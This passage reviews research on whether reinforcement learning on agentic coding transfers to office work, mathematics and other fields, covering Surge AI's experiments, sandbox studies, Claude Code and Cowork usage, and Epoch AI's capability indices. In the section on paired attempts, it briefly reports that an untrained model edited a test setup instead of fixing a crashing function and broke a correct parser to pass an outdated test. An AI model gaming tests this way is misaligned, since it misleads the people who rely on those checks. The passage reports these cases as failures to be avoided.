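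The two studies without code also found opposite effects. Training on ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score in Liu and colleagues' experiments but raised it for both of Xi and colleagues' models. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues had already trained their model on WebShop, so its score had more room to fall. A model with little agent training may improve on almost any agent task just by learning to act, observe and continue. A strong commercial model already does this, so it is less likely to gain from coding practice in the same way.

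### The missing cross-tests

Luo and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, separately in three fields with nearly identical settings. The success rate rose from about 0.11 to 0.43 in software repair, from 0.22 to 0.52 in web research, and from 0.48 to 0.55 in general tool use. These are training rewards, each measured on the tasks used for that run. The paper was meant to demonstrate a training framework, and it reports no scores for the software agent in the other two fields. Testing each of the three trained agents on new tasks from all three fields would settle much of the question, because it would measure transfer in both directions between code and general tool use, with web research as the unrelated comparison.

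More recent studies of agentic coding RL have not filled the gap. *CodeMidas* (2026) trained a newer Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.5, on 5,545 coding tasks and tested it on five outside benchmarks, all of them software or command-line work. Mehta and colleagues' six tests have the same limit, although one of them, Terminal-Bench 3, includes science, hardware and media problems solved at a command line. The score on that test rose from 1.4% to 12.1%, which suggests that coding practice can help with other subjects as long as the agent still works through a shell. There is more evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to software. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a gain of 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro without any software tasks in training.

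## Working habits shared by office and software tasks: the Surge AI experiments

Surge AI reported the 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro and published two transfer experiments in 2026. In August it reported that training on office work improved software repair, and in October that training on coding tasks improved scores on other coding benchmarks. It attributes both results to better working habits, such as checking a result before declaring it finished. Surge AI sells training data and supplied the tasks for both experiments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks teach general skills.

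### Office training tested on software

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active at a time. Their 363 tasks covered documents, spreadsheets, web research, scheduling and similar work. A program checked the final files and records from each attempt against several criteria. Successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls.

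The original model rarely completed such a task, so the researchers began with supervised training on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks, with a reward based on the share of criteria met. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, a companion paper about the same run, reports results on two more benchmarks.

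| Test | Kind of work | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Office work like the training tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long jobs across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calling | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real code repositories | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line jobs | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

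On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks than the original model. Ritchie and colleagues count 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if training had made no difference, so noise in the test doesn't explain the gain. A second training run might still have produced a larger or smaller gain.

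The Terminal-Bench gain is much weaker evidence because it amounts to two or three tasks out of 89. Some tasks in the original version of that benchmark were also faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average pass rate on one faulty task rose from 5% to 80% after it was repaired.

### Four habits in paired attempts

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the two models' attempts at all 103 tasks that only the trained model had solved, from SWE-Bench Pro, Toolathlon and the held-out office set. Claude Opus 4.8 traced each failed attempt to the earliest point where it went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the raw records. They then sorted the differences into four habits: forming goals, building state, holding to the goal and verifying.

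Forming goals means choosing the right next step toward a larger aim. One office task asked how often clicks on a homepage led to store views. The original model divided clicks by store views, got rates above 100%, and noted that this was strange, but continued. The trained model divided store views by clicks. In a software task, both models found existing functions that did what was needed. The trained model used them, while the original wrote its own version and changed how the program handled missing records.

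Building state means keeping an accurate picture of the situation. In one workbook, the original model read formulas as text and discarded them as non-numeric, even though the report needed their values. The trained model reopened the file to get the calculated numbers. In the matching software case, the original model added a helper function that crashed, instead of using the project's validation code. When its test exposed the crash, it changed the test setup and didn't fix the function.

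Models also abandoned requirements they had already identified or met. In a timetabling task, every course had to be at second-year level. The original model noted that STAT1010 broke this rule, but later chose it while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, it wrote a correct parser and then broke it to pass a test written for the old behaviour. The trained model kept to the goal in both tasks.

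The last habit is checking the result against evidence that could show a mistake. The original model copied 44 books from part of a library catalogue and then inspected only its own copy, so it couldn't tell what was missing. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors. In a software task, the original model checked that its new functions existed but not whether other code still called the old ones.

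These pairs are good illustrations but weak evidence of a general change. A successful attempt will nearly always look more careful than a failed attempt at the same task, and the researchers picked the clearest examples. They did not analyse the 35 or so SWE-Bench Pro tasks that only the original model solved. If the original model looked more careful on those tasks, we could learn little from the pairs about the effect of training.

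Measurements over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are more convincing, because they include failures by both models.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only inspection commands per attempt | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Retrieved text that the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Attempts that included a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts with further editing after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |

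The trained model reread less and tested much more. The rise in testing is the clearest sign that a habit carried over from office work to software. The share of attempts with a formal test rose by about 36 percentage points, but the success rate rose by only 5.8, so much of the extra testing did not lead to a working solution. Ritchie and colleagues found no clean measure of holding to a goal, so the evidence for that habit comes only from the pairs.

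### Why the cause remains a hypothesis

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the office tasks taught these habits because the model had to split large jobs into parts, combine evidence from several sources, satisfy conflicting constraints and build on its own earlier results. They call this causal link a hypothesis because they did not vary any of these requirements separately. They also trained only one model, once, and did not compare it with a copy trained on software. Greater persistence or better tool use could therefore explain part of the gain, and a transfer ratio cannot be calculated without knowing the gain from training on software directly.

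The supervised stage makes it even harder to credit reinforcement learning with the gains. The model may have learned to test and reread from Kimi K2.6's attempts, and neither paper reports benchmark scores between the two stages. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the prompts, and that could be true here too.

The reward also gave direct credit for effort. According to the companion paper, an attempt that met less than half of the criteria received a minimum reward of 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, plus 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. An attempt that made six calls to four tools and ended normally could therefore earn 0.40 without meeting any criterion. Learning to keep trying and finish properly would help on almost any agent test. But the reward gave no specific credit for running software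 tests, so the minimum reward is a less obvious explanation for that change.

The training set contained no software engineering tasks, but the model also practised with some of the same tools that coding agents use. The companion paper lists terminals and the Bash command shell among the training categories, and coding agents rely heavily on both.

### Coding training tested on more coding

In the October experiment, Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, which avoids the problem of using a teacher. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks passed, or zero if the model broke existing behaviour.

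Suppose a task has 12 requested checks and the model makes four attempts. The first passes 9 checks, the second passes 3, the third passes none, and the fourth passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature. The rewards are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training therefore favours the incomplete but safe solution over the complete one that broke a feature. If only full success earned a reward, all four attempts would score zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

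The trained model improved on all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
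| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

In DeepSWE, agents add new features to existing projects. Epoch AI notes that the DeepSWE tasks are written from scratch, which limits the chance that a model saw the solutions in training. In SWE-Marathon, agents build complete systems, which can take them hours.

Most of the individual gains are uncertain, but the combined results are stronger evidence of improvement. The pooled gain was 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, when the researchers counted Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 only once because they share most of their tasks. As in the August experiment, there was only one training run. Repeated tests can also give different results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a 66-task version of Terminal-Bench five times and found that 27% to 42% of the tasks, depending on the model, moved from one band of results to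 another.

### Unfinished work and four kinds of failure

Mehta and colleagues argue that the model mainly learned to finish its work. When they ran the original model on DeepSWE, its median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. By reading paired attempts, they identified four recurring failures:

- **Lost requirements.** In a task with 20 requirements, the original model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place. It failed 16 of 137 tests.
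- **Narrow testing.** The original model tested only the kind of function its code could handle, although the request also covered another kind.
- **Silent regressions.** Asked to stop a website's layout from shifting, the original model deleted two components, although the task required it to preserve the visible elements.
- **Weak ground truth.** The original model treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then checked its solver against data built on the same assumption.

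The trained model avoided each mistake on the same task. For the physics problem, it built a two-dimensional case with a known exact solution and used that case to find an instability in its solver.

However, the researchers chose only tasks that the trained model solved and the original did not, so in these examples the trained model had to avoid the mistakes that made the original fail. They did not publish how often each of the four failures occurred before and after training. The higher scores suggest that such failures became rarer, but don't show which ones. A drop in silent regressions probably accounts for little of the gain on DeepSWE, because 84% of the original model's failed attempts broke no existing behaviour.

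The trained model's median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98, whereas software training in *SkyRL-Agent* made the agent search for longer. Greater persistence is therefore unlikely to explain this result. The drop fits the researchers' account, since a model that understands the request and chooses better tests could plausibly finish sooner.

The October failures closely match the August habits. Losing a requirement is a failure to hold to the goal, and testing a solver against the model's own assumption is a failure to verify. This could mean that office and coding tasks teach the same way of working. But largely the same team drew up both lists by reading attempts, so some of the match may come from how the team interpreted them.

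### The missing test from code to office work

If office and software tasks teach the same habits, training on coding should improve office work. Surge AI did not test this, since all six benchmarks in the October experiment involve coding or work at a terminal.

The test would have been fairly easy to run. The same company had used Toolathlon, τ²-bench and BFCL-V4 two months earlier, and could have run them on Kimi K2.7 Code before and after training. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page lists several newer benchmarks for office work, including GDPval-AA, with tasks from 44 occupations, and AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos.

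A better experiment would train a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on coding tasks, using the August recipe. Direct training in the August run raised the score on held-out office tasks by 17.5 points, which gives the denominator of the transfer ratio. The office set has only 40 tasks, so a reliable answer would need a larger test. It would also need a comparison run on an unrelated subject.

The August result doesn't settle the question, because transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on office-style tool use helped contest programming more than code training helped tool calling. Surge AI's office tasks covered 27 categories and many tools, while its coding tasks came in two formats and the model worked on all of them through a command shell. The greater variety of the office tasks may have forced the model to learn habits that work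 elsewhere, as the research on environment properties would suggest.

### Science, hardware and media at the command line

Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 come closest to testing the coding-trained model outside software. Their tasks span seven domains, including science, hardware and media. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3, the files its tasks require include music scores, engineering drawings and records of business decisions.

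Mehta and colleagues give only overall scores, not the results by domain that would show whether coding practice helped with these subjects. Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 4 has no breakdown either. The examples in the October paper include a physics solver and a hardware design task, and the training set had nothing on either subject, so the gains weren't confined to ordinary software. A full breakdown would still be very noisy, because the trained model solved only eight tasks on version 3 and five on version 4, spread over seven domains.

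Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly by subject, so a single Terminal-Bench 4.0 score is a poor guide to how well a model handles any one field. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 57.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The same page lists them at 40.0% and 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a separate set of research tasks that Terminal-Bench describes as covering fields from the life sciences to engineering.

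### SWE-2 and the effect of the base model

One commercial coding model's results on software tests differ greatly from its results on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained the model from Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning and describes it in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The table gives Cognition's own figures. FrontierCode is Cognition's benchmark of changes to real software projects, and Grok 4.6 is a model from xAI.

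| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Grok 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 20.3 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

SWE-2 beats Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE and comes within about a point of GPT-6 Astra, but it solves about half as many tasks as either on Terminal-Bench 4. Similarly, Grok 4.6 scores nearly the same as Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE but more than 35 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4. Strong results on repository work therefore do not guarantee strong results on harder, more varied terminal work.

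Kimi K3 already had the gap before Cognition's coding training began, so the gap isn't evidence that the training failed to transfer. The training added 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, the broader test, and 4.5 on DeepSWE. However, it removed a smaller share of the remaining failures on Terminal-Bench 4, about 7% compared with 14% on DeepSWE.

Comparing models that share a base is more informative. LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* page states that SWE-1.7, Cognition's previous model, started from Kimi K2.7 Code, the model that Surge AI used, so the two companies applied different coding training to the same base. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Surge AI's version scored 82.0% and Cognition's 81.5%. On Terminal-Bench 4, both scored 7.6%, compared with zero for the base in Surge AI's test. Kimi K3 scored 21.5% before Cognition trained it, so moving to a newer base made more difference than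 either company's coding training.

Even this doesn't separate the effect of the base model from that of training on code, because Kimi K3 had already had extensive reinforcement learning on agentic coding. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra differ from it in pretraining, later training and probably size. The gap also may not persist in later models from the same family. Artificial Analysis now lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first on Terminal-Bench 4, with 67.2%, but a leaderboard can't show whether the improvement came from more training on code, broader training or a better base model.

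The gap might come from difficulty rather than subject matter. Terminal-Bench 4 includes hard software tasks and allows agents up to eight hours, so SWE-2 could be losing points on software as well as on science or media. Scores by domain would help separate these explanations, as would data on how close the failed attempts came to passing, which Mehta and colleagues reported for DeepSWE. If SWE-2 usually misses one or two checks, better working habits might close much of the gap. If it rarely gets near a solution, it probably lacks knowledge or skills that more careful work cannot supply.

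## Code as a means of doing other work: Claude Code and sandbox training

A model that can write and run code can also use it for office work and other jobs unrelated to software, even if its knowledge and working habits have not improved. People often confuse this with skill transfer, the idea that practice at coding makes a model reason better about other subjects. Both could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

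Suppose a freelancer has 400 bank transactions and needs to total the year's business expenses for a tax return. A model working only in text has to go through every line and add up long columns of figures, and one mistake makes the total wrong. A model with a computer can instead write a short script that puts payments to train companies under travel and payments to software suppliers under subscriptions, then adds up each group. The script can also list the payments that match no rule, so the model has to work through only those itself.

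This improvement needs no change in general reasoning, because the model is the same in both cases. It could already identify which costs usually count as business expenses and write a twenty-line program. The only difference is that it can now run the program. Better coding would still help by making its scripts more reliable, but a mathematics test without tools would not measure that benefit. Running a script also doesn't correct the model's judgment, so if the model wrongly treats commuting as deductible, the script will apply that mistake to every train ticket.

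### Separating the tool from the training

To tell the two effects apart, an experiment needs four scores: the original model and the trained model, each tested with and without the tool. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the scores without the tool, before and after training, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the points that the tool adds to each. The gain measured with the tool is then

$$(a_1 + b_1) - (a_0 + b_0) = (a_1 - a_0) + (b_1 - b_0)$$

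The effect of the tool alone is $b_0$, found by testing the untrained model with and without the tool. The change in unaided ability is $a_1 - a_0$, and $b_1 - b_0$ measures what the model learned about using the tool.

*Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports three of the four scores. The team, mostly at the Chinese company Meituan, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems alone while letting them run Python. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, and the format of the tool calls could add or subtract another point. The table shows average scores on three tests outside the training set: GPQA, TheoremQA (questions that require applying a theorem) and WebInstruct (questions from many subjects).

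| Model size | Original, no tool | Original, with tool | Trained, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 44.7 | 38.7 | 53.2 |
| 32 billion parameters | 51.8 | 46.6 | 62.0 |

Access to Python lowered the untrained models' scores by 5 or 6 points. After training, the models with Python scored 8.5 and 10.2 points higher than the untrained models without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned a way of using tools that works across subjects.

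The researchers do not report the trained model's score without Python. Huan and colleagues' experiment showed that mathematics training can improve other subjects without any tool, so some of the gain may be ordinary transfer. The researchers also report the same upward trend in philosophy, where running Python should seldom help. Learning the tool-call format probably contributed too. Offering Python to the smaller model cut its MATH500 score from 51.9 to 18.0, and during training the score for correctly formatted tool calls rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

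*AutoTIR* (2025) comes closer to supplying the missing comparison. It trained a model to decide for itself when to use a tool. Prohibiting tools significantly lowered the model's performance on every benchmark, and the researchers conclude that without tools its improvement over the ordinary instruct model would be limited. But its scores fell on IFEval and on two mathematics tests when they pushed it to use tools on open-ended instructions.

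### A computer without any training

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the sandbox alone on seven models. Their system, LLM-in-Sandbox, gives a model an isolated virtual computer with a command shell, a file editor and internet access. They tested six subjects, none of which was programming, using AIME 2025 for mathematics and IFBench for instruction following. For the long-document questions, they stored the documents as files in the sandbox, whereas the ordinary test put them in the prompt. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost with the sandbox.

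| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
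| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

The paper describes the stronger models' gains as consistent across all subjects, but the table contains some large losses. Excluding Qwen3-4B, scores rose by an average of 8.2 points in mathematics and about 5 in physics and instruction following, but fell by 0.4 in biomedicine. This is roughly what one would expect if the models use code as a tool, since a program can calculate and count but helps little with medical questions that depend on knowledge and clinical judgment.

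In one instruction-following task, the model had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. Its first drafts had 90, 95 and 91 characters. It then wrote a program to search combinations of candidate sentences and found 363 that met the conditions, without needing to get better at counting letters.

The sandbox offers more than code, however. In a chemistry task, one model downloaded software that converts compound names into molecular structures. Internet access could also let a model look up test answers, so Cheng and colleagues reworded the problems and checked a sample of the attempts by hand. Models often wrote and read more text with the sandbox. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 3,600 tokens per chemistry question to 22,000 and gained 1.1 points. But Kimi used about 40% fewer tokens in mathematics and still gained 4.2 points, so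 extra text can't fully explain the gains.

Qwen3-4B did worse in four of the six subjects. It averaged 23.7 turns per task, nearly twice as many as the stronger models, but used files and calculations far less than they did. Access to a computer evidently helps only models that can already use one effectively.

### Training inside the sandbox

The researchers then tried to teach this skill with reinforcement learning. The main training tasks asked questions about documents such as encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and exams. The documents were stored as files in the sandbox, often among irrelevant ones, and the model had to find the right material and write its answer to a file. A control run used the same tasks as plain text with no sandbox. They also trained Qwen3-4B in the sandbox on mathematics alone and on software repair alone. These are Qwen3-4B's average scores over the six subjects,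 with differences taken before rounding.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Without sandbox | With sandbox | Points added by sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 26.1 | −3.6 |
| Documents, text only | 29.3 | 28.4 | −0.9 |
| Documents, in sandbox | 31.2 | 36.1 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics, in sandbox | 31.2 | 34.1 | +2.9 |
| Software repair, in sandbox | 30.1 | 26.3 | −3.8 |

Training on documents in the sandbox raised the model's score with the sandbox by 10.0 points. Only 1.5 of those points came from better unaided ability, and the other 8.5 came from better use of the computer, which may include learning to submit an answer in the required file. The model's average number of turns fell from 23.7 to 7.0.

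Cheng and colleagues argue that the habits learned in the sandbox also improve reasoning without it. In answers written without the sandbox, phrases such as "let's verify" rose from about 20 per answer to 37. However, a model can write such phrases without checking anything. More than half of the gain without the sandbox also came from AIME. The larger Qwen3-Coder gained a little over one point without the sandbox, about the same as after text-only training. With the sandbox, it gained 2.3 points on average, nearly all from a 12.2-point rise on long documents.

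The software run bears directly on whether agentic coding RL helps with other work. It raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 11.2 to 17.4, but the six-subject average barely changed, with or without the sandbox. On AIME, the software-trained model still did much worse with a computer (36.5) than without one (47.5). It had practiced running commands and editing files but had not learned to use those skills on a mathematics problem.

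With the sandbox, software training added 4.0 points on AIME and mathematics training added 18.5, a transfer ratio of 0.22. Without it, the ratio was 0.20. In the other direction, mathematics training added 4.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and software training added 6.2, a ratio of 0.65. As in the earlier comparisons, mathematics training transferred to code more than code training transferred to mathematics. But the model is very small and learned only a little about software repair, and with one score per kind of training, the ratios are rough. The result still weakens the assumption that a model trained to code will automatically use code well elsewhere. Qwen3-Coder, a specialized coding model, gained more from the sandbox in mathematics than any other model did, but it also differs from Qwen3-4B in size and in the rest of its training.

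### Claude Code outside software

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a Claude model run commands and edit files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (September 2025) explains why the company dropped "Code" from the name of the toolkit behind it. Staff were already using Claude Code for research, note-taking and video creation, and Anthropic had found that a programmer's tools also made Claude effective at other digital work. For example, when a user of Anthropic's chat product asks for a spreadsheet, presentation or Word document, Claude writes a Python script that produces the file.

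*Claude Code is about so much more than coding*, a January 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, makes a similar case to readers who don't program. It argues that an agent that can code can do almost anything a person does on a computer, and compares the agent's ability to that of "someone smart on their first day of work". The writer, who had no coding experience, had used Claude Code to draft a tax filing from bank statements and invoices, reformat spreadsheets and book theater tickets, and reported that the tax draft was entirely correct. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, likewise calls Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool.

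These reports come from enthusiastic users and include no count of failed tasks. The Transformer author also gave Claude control of a web browser, so code was not the only tool.

On January 12, Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who find a command line intimidating. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that it was at first available only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), developers had begun using Claude Code "for almost everything else", and Cowork is built on the same foundations. Once a user gives it access to a folder, Claude can sort the files or turn screenshots into a list of expenses. Anthropic has since begun merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*).

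Extending a coding agent to office work therefore seems to have depended heavily on a new interface, which fits the idea of code as a means of doing other work. But this doesn't show that coding practice gave Claude its office skills, because large developers train their models on many kinds of task, and Anthropic also supplied Cowork with add-on "skills" for producing documents and presentations.

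Usage data show that people also use these tools for work other than programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share devoted to writing documents and analyzing data rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Cowork is used much less for programming. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sampled 1.2 million sessions from May and found that software development made up 8.7%, compared with 33.4% for business processes and operations and 16.4% for content creation.

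The evidence on success is limited, and popularity alone does not show quality. In the Claude Code study, people in software occupations reached "verified success" in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. A session counted only if a model judged that the user had succeeded and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit approval. A session in which an accountant accepts a correct spreadsheet without saying so may therefore not count. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone used the results.

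Knowledge of the task made a larger difference than occupation. Among comparable sessions, users whom the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. In the tax example, knowing which expenses are deductible matters more than being able to write the script, because it helps the user give Claude better rules and notice when it applies a wrong one.

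### The finished product and the process

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, raised a different objection in June 2026. He argued that such tools treat the finished product as what matters, while much knowledge work depends on the process.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, describes the tool as "built around the outcome" and promises a finished deliverable. For a tax return, that is probably what the user wants. But managers who draw up a budget may also learn where the money goes and settle disagreements along the way. They may do neither if an agent hands them the spreadsheet, even if it is correct.

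Anthropic's publications contain a partial answer to Mollick, though not a direct reply. According to the product page, consequential decisions remain with the user. In the Claude Code study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Anthropic also describes roughly half of Cowork use as "the work around the work", such as status updates and slide decks, which leaves people more time for their expertise.

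That answer works best for formatting and filing. It is less convincing for a status update, since a manager who gathers the facts may discover a problem that a tidy summary would hide. The division of decisions doesn't settle the matter either, because people often change their minds about what to do while working out how to do it. Rewards based on the final state of a task also do not measure what a person would have learned by doing it. The office training at Surge AI, for example, scored the files and records that the model left behind.

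## Coding scores and broad capability in the strongest models

The strongest commercial models have become much better at coding over the past two years, and better at most other things. Transfer from coding could explain this, but so could companies training their models on many subjects at once while also improving the underlying model. Outsiders can't retrain one of these models leaving out the code training, so they have to look for patterns in the scores of finished models.

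### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, works out how hard each benchmark is by using models that have taken more than one. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder. Epoch can then compare models that took different benchmarks.

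Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the method:

$$\text{predicted score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that controls how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

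Suppose a model improves from 140 to 150, and two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150 and the same slope of 0.1. Its predicted score rises from 73% to 88% on the easier benchmark and from 27% to 50% on the harder one. The same improvement adds 15 percentage points on one and 23 on the other, so a larger gain on a coding benchmark than on an office benchmark doesn't necessarily mean coding improved more.

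Epoch AI reports that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the faster rise suggests that this kind of training has helped across many benchmarks, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from code. The size of the rise also depends on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point step need not be the same increase in ability at every level.

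Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability from its coding or mathematics scores alone. Epoch warns against using these indices to check whether coding has advanced faster than other skills. If every new model made a big jump in coding, the coding benchmarks would get steeper slopes in the general index, and the coding index would still rise at the same pace as the general index.

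However, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have usually scored above their general index on software and below it on mathematics. This pattern would be hard to explain if software skill carried over fully to mathematics. But the index compares models with each other, so the deficit could just mean that Anthropic's competitors trained harder on mathematics. The deficit may also be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general scores.

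### The common factor and what remains

Models that do well in one subject usually do well in others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests put the models in exactly the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's method notes give these figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

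Epoch points out that release dates inflate correlations of this kind, so the small difference is weaker evidence for a general ability than it looks. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together in children of different ages, though neither causes the other.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half of that variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, including those for the coding tests Aider polyglot (0.29) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23), GPQA (0.30), and a set of AIME-style mathematics problems (0.28).

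The second component was of borderline significance when Epoch compared it with components from random data, and the rest looked like noise. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Jobs in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
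| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

The component seems to separate models that are good at agentic tasks from models that are good at vision and perhaps mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch interprets this to mean that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and that its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further work on mathematics.

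That interpretation goes slightly further than the weights support. None of the benchmarks in the table is mainly a programming test, and the coding benchmarks align with the general component instead. The second component is therefore stronger evidence that skill at operating a computer can vary separately from mathematical skill than that coding skill can.

Most models have scores for only some of the tests, so Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look more one-dimensional than they are. Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from that year that found only one.

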